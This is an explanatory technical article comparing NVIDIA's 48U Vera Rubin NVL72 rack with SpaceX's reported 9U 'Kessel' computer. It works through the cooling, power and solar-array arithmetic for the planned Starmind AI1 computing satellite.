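# SpaceX's Kessel: a Vera Rubin NVL72 in 9U instead of a 48U rack

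## The standard Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and what fills its 48U

Kessel is the reported code name of a computer that SpaceX is developing for use on the ground and in satellites. It reportedly holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same processors as the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's 2026 rack-sized computer for data centres. GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the arithmetic in AI, and CPUs are general-purpose processors that supply them with data and instructions. NVIDIA's rack has 48U of height for equipment, while one analyst firm reported in November 2026 that Kessel takes up about 9U.

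SpaceX is an American company that builds the Falcon and Starship rockets and the Starlink satellites. Its planned first-generation computing satellite, Starmind AI1, is to carry one 72-GPU system. NVIDIA designed Kyber Galaxy, its space version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, with SpaceX and announced it on 1 December 2026. Kyber Galaxy may or may not be the same machine as Kessel.

The rack unit, written U or RU, is the standard measure of equipment height in a rack and equals 44.45 mm (1.75 inches). Nine units make 400 mm and 48 make 2,134 mm, so Kessel would need a little under a fifth of the standard rack's height. Machines of the same height in units can still differ in depth and width.

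### Why 72 GPUs work as one computer

Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. In a model with a trillion parameters stored at four bits each, the parameters alone take up 500 GB. Such a model therefore has to run across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results at every step. Traffic is particularly heavy in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and route each piece of text to only a few of them. The sub-networks sit on different GPUs, so data must constantly move between chips. In its January statement launching the Rubin generation, NVIDIA (2026) gave the demands of these models as a reason for its fast links.

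Those links, called NVLink, let each GPU move 3.6 terabytes per second, or about 260 TB/s for all 72, according to NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet. NVIDIA lists 28.8 TB/s, a ninth as much, for the ordinary network between racks. Software can therefore treat the 72 GPUs in a rack almost as one very large processor, but a model that extends into a second rack has to use a much slower connection.

The GPUs are not cabled directly to one another. Instead, each GPU connects to all 36 switch chips, so a message between any two GPUs can pass through a single switch chip, according to *Vera Rubin*, a technical analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The links are copper and have to reach about a metre. Fast electrical signals fade in copper within a short distance, so packing the trays tightly keeps the links short enough for the signals, as well as saving floor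 space.

### The parts, from top to bottom

The Vera Rubin rack is laid out much like its predecessors, the GB200 and GB300 racks, whose layout Norton (2025) presented in *Case Study* on behalf of NVIDIA's mechanical engineers. Network switches for management sit at the top. Below them are ten compute trays, nine switch trays and eight more compute trays, each a flat module that slides into the rack. Power supplies sit above and below the trays. Placing the switch trays in the middle keeps every compute tray fairly close to a switch.

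The rack has 18 **compute trays**, each 1U high and holding four GPUs and two CPUs. According to Chu and colleagues, two boards at the back of the tray each carry two GPUs and one CPU, while the front half holds eight network adapters, storage drives, a power module, management electronics and a further processor for networking and security. The network adapters sit on modules stacked two high, each less than half a unit tall including its cooling plate. A midplane, which is a circuit board that modules plug into from both sides, stands between the front and back. NVIDIA introduced it to eliminate the cables inside the tray, which assembly workers easily damaged. Kessel reportedly extends the same idea to the cabling of the whole rack.

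The nine **switch trays** are 1U each and contain four NVLink switch chips apiece but no GPUs. Together they take up 9U, the reported height of the entire Kessel system.

**Power shelves.** Four 3U shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts. Each shelf contains six power supplies of roughly 18 kW and delivers 110 kW. Supermicro's *Brochure AI SuperCluster NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists eight 1U shelves of 33 kW each for the GB200 rack, so power conversion has grown from 8U to 12U in the newer design. Chu and colleagues describe the four shelves as N+1 redundancy, which means one more than the load requires, but two shelves could already supply a 220 kW rack.

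**Management switches.** Server maker GIGABYTE's product page, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, lists two "out-of-band" switches. Operators use them to monitor and restart equipment over a network separate from the one that carries the data. GIGABYTE doesn't give their height, but such switches are usually 1U each.

The cables, busbar and manifolds stand upright behind the trays, adding depth to the rack without using any of its 48 units. Four cartridges hold the NVLink cables. NVIDIA counted more than 5,000 cables in the GB200 rack, and the number has not changed. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the data rate without adding cables by having both ends of a wire pair transmit at the same time, with each end subtracting a copy of its own signal from what arrives. Otherwise the rack would have needed about 10,000 cables, and the bundle had already caused reliability problems at half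 that number. The busbar is a thick copper conductor that runs the height of the rack and feeds power to every tray. The manifolds are vertical pipes that supply coolant on one side and collect it on the other.

The heights add up as follows. The last row before the total is simply what remains.

| Part | Number | Height of each | Total height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 1U | 18U |
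| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 1U | 9U |
| Power shelves | 4 | 3U | 12U |
| Management switches | 2 | 1U (assumed) | 2U |
| Cable cartridges, busbar, manifolds | – | behind the trays | 0U |
| Remaining space | – | – | 7U |
| **Total** | | | **48U** |

The contents of the remaining 7U depend on the builder and the customer. They may include a coolant distribution unit, which pumps coolant through the trays and transfers their heat to the building's water. Supermicro, in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, offers this unit either inside the rack or at the end of a row. It usually stands outside the rack and serves about ten racks, in which case the 48U contain no pumps or heat exchangers.

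Without the power shelves, management switches and spare space listed in the table, the rack would still need 27U, or 1,200 mm, for its compute and switch trays. That is three times Kessel's reported height, so if that figure is right, SpaceX must also have packed the computing parts more tightly.

### Which unit the 48U refers to

Makers sometimes quote the rack's height in two different units, which can cause confusion. NVIDIA built the rack on designs from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for open data-centre hardware that has its own 48 mm rack unit, the OU. Vertiv (2026), which sells an empty frame for the GB200 version, lists it as "44OU / 48RU".

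The 48U are standard rack units. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the current rack as 48U and 2,300 mm tall from floor to top, and 48 of the taller Open Compute units would be slightly more than that, at 2,304 mm. The power shelf also matches standard units. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives the height of a 3U shelf as 131.4 mm, which is just under three standard units (133 mm) but well short of three Open Compute units (144 mm).

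Norton's slides list more trays per rack and a shorter path for NVLink signals among the advantages of the smaller rack unit. They put the saving over the 27 compute and switch trays at about 120 mm, but multiplying the difference between the two units by 27 gives 96 mm. NVIDIA thought shortening the cables by roughly 10 cm was worth departing from the Open Compute unit.

### Dimensions, mass, power and cooling

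The rack is 600 mm wide and 2,300 mm tall, including the structure above and below the 48 units of usable space. The basic frame is 1,068 mm deep, and a 132 mm extension at the back brings the depth to 1,200 mm, which GIGABYTE also gives for the Vera Rubin version.

The rack's mass is less certain, as NVIDIA's datasheet doesn't list it. The commonly used figure of about 1.5 tonnes matches the 3,300 pounds that HPE, another server maker, gives for a fully loaded rack of the previous generation, including coolant. *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the Vera Rubin rack at "nearly two tons", which would be up to 1.8 tonnes if these are American tons. The larger power shelves and additional switch chips make an increase plausible, but a rounded figure from an aggregator is weak evidence for it. Vertiv's empty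 frame weighs 180 kg, about an eighth of HPE's total.

Chu and colleagues estimate that the rack draws between 180 and 220 kW, depending on a setting the operator controls in software. Each GPU may use 1,800 watts at the lower setting and 2,300 watts at the higher one, which raises the rack's consumption by about 20% and its performance by considerably less. Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE allows for up to 240 kW.

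The highest number, 250 kW, is a limit of the rack design. NVIDIA contributed its Vera Rubin rack and compute-tray designs to the Open Compute Project on 12 October 2026, according to a report from the project's summit in San Jose (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). The designs belong to MGX, NVIDIA's modular architecture for racks and trays. The new version of the specification, MGX 1.2, covers racks of up to 250 kW, a liquid-cooled busbar for 5,000 amperes, liquid connections that join without manual work, native 19-inch equipment and denser rack designs (Mitchell, 2026, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*). Other manufacturers can now build to the same measurements and connections.

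To deliver 220 kW at 50 volts, the busbar has to carry 4,400 amperes, far more than the 2,900 amperes for which NVIDIA rated the previous generation's busbar. This current heats the busbar, and since the rack no longer has fans to remove the heat, coolant has to flow through the busbar as well.

Liquid also carries all the other heat out of the Vera Rubin trays, where every module has a metal cold plate with coolant running through it. In the GB200 and GB300 compute trays, air carried off about 15% of the heat. NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin system for coolant that arrives at 45°C. At that temperature a data centre can often cool its water with outside air alone, without chillers, which are refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity. Chu and colleagues expect the coolant to leave the rack at up to 65°C. If it warms by 20 degrees, removing 220 kW would take a flow of roughly 2.6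 litres per second, assuming the coolant behaves like water. Most operators of the previous generation still supply water at 20 to 30°C, although that hardware can also run with water above 40°C.

### Features for a building with technicians

Much of this design makes sense because people work around the rack. The network ports, storage drives and management connections face the front aisle, where data-centre staff stand. Power, coolant and NVLink connect at the back. These rear connections are "blind-mate", meaning guides align the two halves as a technician pushes the tray in, so nobody has to reach behind the rack. The coolant couplings, called quick disconnects, have valves that close when the halves separate, so a technician can remove a tray without draining the loop.

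NVIDIA says a switch tray can be replaced while the rack keeps running, and its software can route NVLink traffic around a fault. At the launch in January, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that a compute tray took five minutes to assemble, down from two hours. By July NVIDIA was giving the time as one minute.

A satellite has no technician to replace a part that fails in orbit, so the remaining hardware has to work around the failure if it can. The rails, the couplings on each tray and the clearance for sliding 27 trays in and out would be of little use after launch. Modules that plug together quickly still help in the factory, where workers assemble and test the computer and replace faulty parts before it flies. *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026), an article in the Chinese electronics magazine 电子产品世界, makes a similar point about data centres, where automatic connections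 for power and coolant save work in assembly and testing as well as in maintenance.

The power shelves depend even more directly on the building, because each one takes in three-phase alternating current at 415 to 480 volts, the form in which a large data centre distributes electricity. The busbar carries power at 50 volts straight to the GPU boards, where converters lower the voltage to 12 volts and then to about 1 volt. Keeping the voltage high for as long as possible reduces losses, which grow with the square of the current. A board that draws 4,800 watts needs 96 amperes at 50 volts but 400 at 12 volts, so the same conductor would lose about 17 times as much power at the lower voltage.

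Some data centres are already moving the first conversion out of the rack. They can put the equipment in a separate cabinet that supplies direct current at 800 volts, but the Vera Rubin trays accept only 50 volts, so the computer rack still needs shelves to step the voltage down. Similarly, a satellite doesn't need the alternating-current stage that takes up part of the 12U, because its solar panels produce direct current, but it still has to convert their output to a voltage the boards can use.

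## June 2026: how the AI1 satellite is meant to get rid of its heat

A satellite can't connect to a building's cooling water either, so it has to carry its own equipment to send the computer's heat into space. SpaceX presented its plan for AI1 in a half-hour video posted on X on 8 June 2026, according to *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space*, an article on Space.com. Chief executive Elon Musk appeared in the video with Ian Dahl, the director of satellite engineering. The video came out three days before SpaceX was due to price its shares for the stock market, and Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) describes it as promotional.

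Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* gives the main figures. AI1's computers use 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, and the satellite measures 70 metres from tip to tip when unfolded. Its liquid radiators, panels that shed heat by emitting infrared radiation, also unfold in orbit and have an area of up to 110 m². The satellite also has redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. SpaceX's own page, *Starmind*, lists the same power and span and a height of 20 metres, but no radiator area.

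Musk compared the computing load to one rack of NVIDIA's previous generation, the GB300, which draws around 140 kW. A Vera Rubin rack draws more, at 180 to 220 kW. SpaceX later raised the satellite's average power to 175 kW.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the power supply limits how much heat AI1 has to shed over time. Quartz (2026) reported that the solar panels in the June design produce 150 kW. The average heat load should therefore be between the 120 kW the computers use and 150 kW. The other 30 kW has to cover pumps, communications and losses in power conversion.

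### From the chip to the radiator

The first steps are the same as in a data centre. Heat passes from each chip through its packaging into the coolant in a cold plate. Pumps then move the warm coolant to the radiator panels, where it spreads its heat over a large surface, cools and returns to the chips. SpaceX hasn't named the coolant. One option is water, which *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes for a much smaller system. In that design, the water runs through cold plates and then through thin aluminium tubes in the radiator, with graphite sheets to spread the heat between the tubes. Water holds a lot of heat per kilogram and also gives the electronics some protection from radiation, but it could freeze if the satellite spent long in shadow.

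The amount of coolant the pumps have to move follows from a simple formula:

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

A coolant's specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules for water. If water warms by 20 degrees as it passes the chips, carrying away 120 kW of heat takes 120 ÷ (4.18 × 20), or about 1.4 kilograms (roughly 1.4 litres) of water per second. Ordinary pumps can handle that flow.

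A smaller temperature rise in the coolant would keep all the chips closer to the temperature at which it enters, but would take more pumping power. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an engineering analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates a pump's power as the pressure it must overcome times the volume it moves per second, divided by its efficiency. With an assumed pressure of two bar and an efficiency of 50%, AI1's pumps would use about 0.6 kW. Halving the temperature rise requires twice the flow, which in the same pipes would raise the pressure roughly fourfold. The pumps would then need about eight times as much power, or more than 4 kW.

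These numbers help in assessing SpaceX's claim that its satellites cut the power needed for cooling by an order of magnitude because they have no chillers, cooling towers or fans. Google and Meta, whose data centres are among the most efficient, use 7–10% of their electricity for cooling, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by the research organisation Forethought. A tenth of that share would be around 1 kW for AI1, which is enough to run the pumps if the coolant is allowed to warm by 20 degrees. Some of the saving doesn't depend on being in space, though, because data centres on Earth with Vera Rubin racks can often do without chillers too.

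### How hot the radiator has to be

In a vacuum the panels can lose heat only as radiation, at a rate that depends on their area and temperature:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the heat emitted in watts, and A is the emitting area in square metres. T is the surface temperature in kelvin, which is the temperature in Celsius plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature, and 0.9 is a reasonable value for a radiator coating.

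The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a small increase in temperature greatly reduces the area it needs. In Turyshev's example, raising a radiator from 350 K (77°C) to 385 K (112°C), an increase of only 10% on the kelvin scale, cuts the area needed for the same heat by about a third.

SpaceX's published figures don't include a radiator temperature, but we can estimate one from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. If AI1 has 110 m² of flat panel and both faces emit, the emitting surface is 220 m². With an emissivity of 0.9 and no heat arriving from outside, the panels would shed 120 kW at about 48°C. They would need to be at 67°C to shed 150 kW, and at about 80°C to shed the later average of 175 kW.

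"Up to 110 m²" could also mean the area of both faces combined. The radiator would then have to reach 109°C to shed 120 kW and about 147°C to shed 175 kW, far too hot for a loop that cools chips directly. According to Forethought, modern chips start to slow down at around 83 to 85°C. Liquid in a cold plate typically runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip, so Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at perhaps 40 to 60°C. A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but it would use extra electricity that also becomes heat, and Forethought judged it more trouble than it was worth. The 110 m² is therefore much more likely to be the area of the panel, with both faces emitting heat.

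In January 2026 Musk gave a higher limit for the chips, writing on X that GPUs are designed to operate at 370 K, or 97°C, a claim quoted in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Even if that holds for the chips, the radiator must be cooler than they are, because heat flows only from warmer to cooler. Turyshev writes the chip temperature as the radiator temperature plus the temperature drops across the chip's packaging, across the cold plate, along the coolant loop and within the radiator panel. Each drop lowers the temperature at which the panel can emit. Processors also leak more current and wear out sooner as they get hotter, so operators usually keep them well below the temperature that would destroy them.

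### Sunlight and infrared from the Earth

The calculation so far assumes that the radiator panels face only cold space. In orbit they also receive direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and infrared from the Earth's surface and atmosphere. The satellite's own solar panels add a little more. The radiator has to emit whatever it absorbs in addition to the computer's heat.

Direct sunlight is the largest of these sources, at 1,361 W/m². A white coating might absorb a fifth of it, or about 270 W/m² on a face pointed directly at the Sun. At 48°C that face emits about 545 W/m², so getting rid of the absorbed sunlight would take half its capacity. Engineers therefore put radiators on the shaded side of a spacecraft, according to SpaceWar. AI1 is to fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, where the Sun stays in nearly the same direction relative to the orbit all year. If SpaceX chooses the version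 that follows the line between day and night, the solar wings can face the Sun almost continuously while the radiators stay edge-on to it.

The Earth's infrared is harder to avoid. A surface that emits infrared well absorbs it equally well, so a coating can't keep it out without also weakening the radiator. The Earth emits about 240 W/m² on average. At AI1's planned altitude of roughly 600 km, a panel with its edge towards the ground would absorb about 50 W/m² on each face. This is a favourable case, with no sunlight on the panel.

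*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes a more cautious 150 W/m² of absorbed heat. The table shows the radiator temperatures for each assumption, calculated with an emissivity of 0.9.

| Heat to shed | Both faces of 110 m² emit, no absorbed heat | Each face absorbs 50 W/m² | Each face absorbs 150 W/m² | 110 m² already counts both faces, no absorbed heat |
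|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 48°C | 56°C | 69°C | 109°C |
| 150 kW | 67°C | 73°C | 84°C | 131°C |
| 175 kW | 80°C | 86°C | 96°C | 147°C |

At 120 kW the June design works if SpaceX keeps sunlight off the panels. At 175 kW the same radiators would have to be about as hot as the chips are allowed to get, or hotter. SpaceX would then need more radiator area, or chips and cold plates that tolerate much warmer coolant.

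In October Musk said that each AI1 would have more than 250 kW of solar panels, and the span had grown to over 75 metres. SpaceX has not given a new radiator area for the higher power, though a larger radiator would be the obvious way to shed the extra heat. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, mentions liquid radiators that unfold in orbit but gives no size for them.

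### Why the Space Station's radiators shed less

The International Space Station is the usual comparison because it has the best-known large cooling system in orbit. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, puts its cooling capacity at roughly 70 kW and its radiator area at 422 m², which is about 166 watts per square metre of panel. AI1's radiator would have to shed about 1,090 watts per square metre, more than six times as much.

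Most of the difference comes from temperature. The Station's cooling system serves a crewed cabin and uses ammonia, so its radiators run at about −40°C. A panel with an emissivity of 0.9 that radiates from both faces gives off about 300 W/m² at that temperature and 3.6 times as much at 48°C.

The remaining gap, between 300 and 166 W/m², is about 70 W/m² for each face, which infrared from the Earth and a little sunlight could account for. The ammonia enters the radiators warmer than it leaves, so the real panels emit somewhat more than 300 W/m² and must lose more of their capacity to absorbed heat, blocked views or spare margin. The AI1 figure of 1,090 W/m² is 120 kW divided by 110 m², so the panels would have to achieve it after all such losses.

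So the Station isn't evidence that AI1's radiator is too small, though it does indicate how heavy older hardware is. Forethought puts the Station's radiators at about 13 watts per kilogram, so AI1 would need more than nine tonnes of them. SpaceX gives the satellite's performance as 70 kW per ton, which implies that the whole satellite weighs only about two tons if the figure refers to peak power.

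### Punctures and pump failures

A liquid radiator can leak if a piece of debris or a micrometeoroid punctures it, and the risk grows with the radiator's size and its time in orbit. Turyshev gives the chance of completing a mission without a puncture as exp(−φAT), where φ is the number of punctures per square metre per year, A is the exposed area and T, in this formula, is the time in years. At a purely illustrative rate of one puncture per 1,000 m² per year, 110 m² of radiator would have a 58% chance of going five years without a puncture.

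With a single loop, one hole could drain the coolant and end the satellite's working life. Designers can divide the radiator into sections with valves between them, so that a leak removes only part of the cooling capacity. SpaceX's redundant loops and shielding address the same risk, but each valve and extra layer adds mass.

Pump failures leave very little time to react. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the example of a 25 kg computing module that still produces 5 kW after its cooling stops. It warms by 0.4 degrees per second and uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that the hardware has to limit its own power automatically, because commands from the ground can't serve as the main protection. A compact computer makes this slightly worse, because it has less metal to absorb the heat and so warms faster at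 the same power.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes an alternative without pumps. Chips are spread across the back of the solar array, and each panel radiates the heat of the few chips attached to it. The satellite would produce 16 MW and have thousands of these panels, with no moving parts in the cooling system. This design would be hard to combine with a 72-GPU computer, whose copper NVLink connections reach only about a metre. The GPUs must therefore sit close together, which concentrates well over 100 kW in a small space, and only a flowing liquid can practically carry that much heat to a radiator many metres across.

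### The dispute over cooling

Doubts about cooling were common before and after the June video. According to an article on the trading platform Webull, Reuters reported in April that experts questioned whether SpaceX could economically manage heat, radiation, launch costs and ageing hardware. In a World Economic Forum article, *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, Pan (2026) argued that cooling might be the biggest obstacle the industry had yet to face.

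Musk had answered such objections in March, telling the trade publication SpaceNews that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space". He pointed to the company's more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, all of which have to shed heat.

How far that experience carries over depends on how much heat a Starlink satellite produces. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* roughly estimates that a V2 Mini would need about 19 m² of two-sided radiator to shed 40 kW at 370 K, but photographs suggest that the real radiators are two to three times smaller. The paper gives several possible reasons, including less efficient solar panels and a finned surface that emits more than a flat one. The simplest is that the satellite produces less heat than assumed. At the same temperature, radiators of that size would shed roughly 13 to 20 kW, so AI1 would have to shed six to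 nine times as much to reach 120 kW. Starlink's cooling also appears to be passive, with solid material conducting heat to the radiator. Thousands of working satellites are good evidence that SpaceX can build radiators and coatings in quantity, but weaker evidence that it can make pumped liquid loops work at 120 kW.

Turyshev makes the most detailed sceptical case, estimating that a satellite with 1 MW of computing would need 2,500 m² of radiator. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, presented this in Universe Today as one of several physical barriers. The radiator is far larger than SpaceX's 110 m², but it is for a satellite with more than eight times AI1's computing power.

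Scaled down to AI1's power, Turyshev's radiator is close in size to SpaceX's. It runs at 77°C and emits 651 W/m², after a 15% deduction for a partly blocked view of space. Subtracting 150 W/m² for absorbed heat leaves about 500 W/m². The calculation also adds a quarter to the computing power for everything else on board, which would bring AI1 from 120 kW to 150 kW. AI1 would then need 300 m² of emitting surface, or 150 m² of panel if both faces emit. SpaceX's figure is about a quarter lower, and a slightly hotter or better-shaded panel could account for the difference.

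Mass is the harder problem. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling* assumes 5 kg per square metre of radiator, including pipes and protection. AI1's radiator would therefore weigh 550 kg if that figure applies to each square metre of panel, or 1,100 kg if each face counts separately. That is roughly a quarter to a half of the satellite's mass of about two tons.

Forethought is more optimistic and expects carbon-fibre panels to reach about 175 watts per kilogram, thirteen times the Station's figure. AI1's radiators would then weigh around 700 kg. In the study's conservative scenario, radiators make up 13% of a satellite's mass and 4.5% of its total cost, and Forethought concludes that cooling is unlikely to decide whether orbital data centres make economic sense. But it acknowledges that nobody has flown radiators of this kind at this scale, and in the most pessimistic estimates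 it found, they make up 60% of the mass. SemiAnalysis thinks orbital data centres will make economic sense only if radiators become much cheaper and the cost of solar panels and launches also falls.

On these numbers, a radiator of roughly the size SpaceX has described could shed 120 kW of heat. SpaceX still has to show that it can build one light enough and keep it from leaking for years.

### Radiator area and the size of the computer

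The radiator area a computer needs depends on the heat to be shed, the radiator's temperature and the quality of its surface, not on the computer's height. A 48U rack and a 9U box therefore need the same radiator if they draw the same power and send out coolant at the same temperature. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) discusses NVIDIA's space computer, but the company hasn't disclosed its power draw, so the computer's dimensions are little help in estimating the size of its radiators.

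The coolant temperatures of NVIDIA's ground rack give a rough estimate of the radiator area needed at different power levels. The coolant enters at 45°C and leaves at up to 65°C, so a radiator on the same loop would average about 55°C, ignoring the small temperature drop between the liquid and the panel's surface. If each face absorbs 50 W/m² from the Earth, one square metre of two-sided panel sheds about 1,080 watts. AI1's original 120 kW then requires 111 m², almost exactly the area SpaceX announced in June. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the company sized its radiator for ordinary data-centre coolant temperatures. The area grows to about 160 m² at 175 kW and about 200 m² at 220 kW, the upper end for a Vera Rubin rack.

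A different package can still affect the radiator indirectly. It might use less electricity, for instance because signals travel a shorter distance, and each kilowatt saved reduces the panel area needed by a little under one square metre. Better cold plates could also reduce the temperature difference between chip and coolant. If that let the coolant run ten degrees warmer without making the chips hotter, the radiator for 175 kW would shrink from about 160 to 140 m².

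## July 2026: more power, so that one satellite can run 72 GPUs

On 16 July, five weeks after the June video, Musk announced on X that SpaceX would raise the satellite's power. Peak power would rise from 150 kW to about 250 kW with help from a battery, and average power from 120 kW to about 160 kW. AI1 could then carry a Vera Rubin NVL72 instead of a computer comparable to a GB300 rack. This account comes second-hand from Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), which summarised Musk's post. Basenor is a Tesla accessories shop that also publishes news.

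The average rose again in August, to 175 kW with a peak of up to 250 kW, according to *SpaceX unveils $100B Louisiana spaceport, targets 175 kW NVIDIA AI system* (Buntz, 2026). The article quotes posts by Musk, but they contain neither number. In them, Musk wrote that SpaceX and NVIDIA had designed a "space-optimized" NVL72 for launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, and called it simpler, cheaper, denser and lighter than a traditional rack. In a press release of 24 August, NVIDIA (2026) also named an optimised NVL72 as the basis of the first Starmind satellite, but gave no power figure.

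| Date | Average power | Peak power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 120 kW | 150 kW | SpaceX |
| 16 July 2026 | about 160 kW | about 250 kW, with battery | Musk, according to Basenor |
| 25 August 2026 | 175 kW | up to 250 kW | Buntz |

The peak of 250 kW is therefore better supported than the average of 175 kW. On 4 August, Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026) still gave the average as about 160 kW, and SpaceX's page still listed the June figures that month. Musk said the average is lower than the peak because GPUs answering requests around the clock use about two-thirds of their peak power. Two-thirds of 250 kW is 167 kW, which is close to both averages.

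### Why the June design fell short

Even at the ground rack's lower setting of 1,800 watts per GPU, the 72 GPUs alone use 130 kW, more than the June satellite's average of 120 kW. The CPUs, switch chips, network adapters and other parts need roughly another 50 kW.

SpaceX could have flown the same computer in the June satellite and slowed it down. With 50 kW set aside for the other parts, the satellite's peak of 150 kW would have left about 1,400 watts for each of the 72 GPUs, and its average of 120 kW would have left just under 1,000 watts. The expensive GPUs would then have run at around half the power they can use.

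The new peak of 250 kW exceeds the 220 kW that the ground rack draws, so the computer could run at its higher setting with some margin. The average of 175 kW is slightly below what the ground rack draws at its lower setting. That is enough if the load averages two-thirds of the peak, but not if the work keeps every GPU fully busy for hours.

None of these numbers is an official rating for the finished computer, because NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy without one, as TechSpot noted. In a technical post on the day of the announcement, NVIDIA (2026) projected up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion low-precision calculations per second, the same peak as the ground rack. The same chips running at the same speed should need similar power. But as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) points out, the 3.6 exaflops is the vendor's peak figure, and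 NVIDIA's notes give no sustained performance for a working satellite.

### Why the power draw swings

A GPU's power use depends on what it is doing. When a language model reads a prompt, it can process many words at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one piece at a time, and the GPU spends more of its time waiting for data from memory. Power use also varies over the day as the number of requests rises and falls.

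Training a model causes faster swings in power draw. Thousands of GPUs may calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, so the whole installation's draw can drop and recover within seconds. SemiAnalysis has described how these swings at a training data centre of around a gigawatt could trigger a blackout, and examined supercapacitors and batteries as remedies.

A satellite has no grid to smooth out such swings, so it needs its own energy storage. Capacitors can cover the fastest swings because they involve very little energy. An extra 100 kW for a tenth of a second is less than 3 watt-hours. Peaks that last minutes need a battery.

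### From the solar panels to the chips

A single solar cell produces a low voltage, so engineers connect many in series to reach a useful one. The voltage at which the cells deliver the most power shifts with their temperature and age, so a controller between the array and the rest of the satellite continually adjusts the array's voltage to match. The controller's output feeds the satellite's main power line. The battery connects to the same line, charging when the panels produce more than the satellite uses and discharging when they produce less.

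More converters bring the power to the voltage the computer accepts, and a busbar or circuit board distributes it to the modules. The last step, down to about 1 volt, is the same as in the ground rack. At that voltage, a 2,300-watt GPU draws about 2,300 amperes, so the last converter has to sit very close to the chip.

Each conversion wastes a little power. If two stages between the array and the computer are each 97% efficient, the array has to produce 186 kW to deliver 175 kW. The other 11 kW becomes heat, which the satellite also has to get rid of.

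### How large the solar array has to be

The array's area follows from the power it has to produce:

area = power ÷ (sunlight × efficiency)

If a solar array facing the Sun turns 25% of the 1,361 W/m² it receives into usable electricity, it produces 340 W/m², so generating 175 kW requires about 510 m².

SpaceX's own design figures imply a larger array. According to Quartz, the June panels were to produce 150 kW at 250 W/m², which works out to an area of 600 m² and an overall efficiency of only 18%. Gaps between the cells, high temperatures and radiation damage could explain why this is lower than 25%. At 250 W/m², producing 175 kW takes 700 m².

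| Output of the array | Area at 25% efficiency | Area at 250 W/m², as in the June design |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kW | 440 m² | 600 m² |
| 175 kW | 510 m² | 700 m² |
| 250 kW | 730 m² | 1,000 m² |

The last row is closest to the larger array Musk described in October. With a span of 75 metres, 1,000 m² of panel would average a little over 13 metres wide, compared with 8.6 metres for the June array. SpaceX would have to make the wings wider as well as longer, unless it uses more efficient cells.

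Like the radiator's size, the array's size depends on the computer's power draw, not its height. At the June rate, cutting the draw by one kilowatt would shrink the array by 4 m².

### How much of the orbit is in shadow

SpaceX says AI1 has a continuous power supply in its sun-synchronous orbit. The gravity of the Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of such an orbit. At an altitude of 600 km and an angle of about 98° to the equator, the plane turns by just under one degree a day. The Earth moves around the Sun at the same rate, so the orbit stays aligned with the Sun.

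A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit can stay in sunlight and have continuous power only if the orbit follows the line between day and night. If the orbit instead passes over places where it is noon and midnight, the satellite spends about 35 minutes of every 97-minute circuit in the Earth's shadow.

Even there, the supply at 600 km isn't quite continuous. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, the Sun's angle to the orbit changes with the seasons, and around one of the two solstices the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on each circuit. From the geometry, this happens for only about three months a year, and for at most about 20 minutes per circuit.

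### What the battery has to cover

A peak of 250 kW is 75 kW above the August average. If the panels supply only the average, ten minutes at peak draws 75 kW × 1/6 hour, or 12.5 kWh, from the battery. The computer could then run 25 kW below its average for half an hour to recharge the battery.

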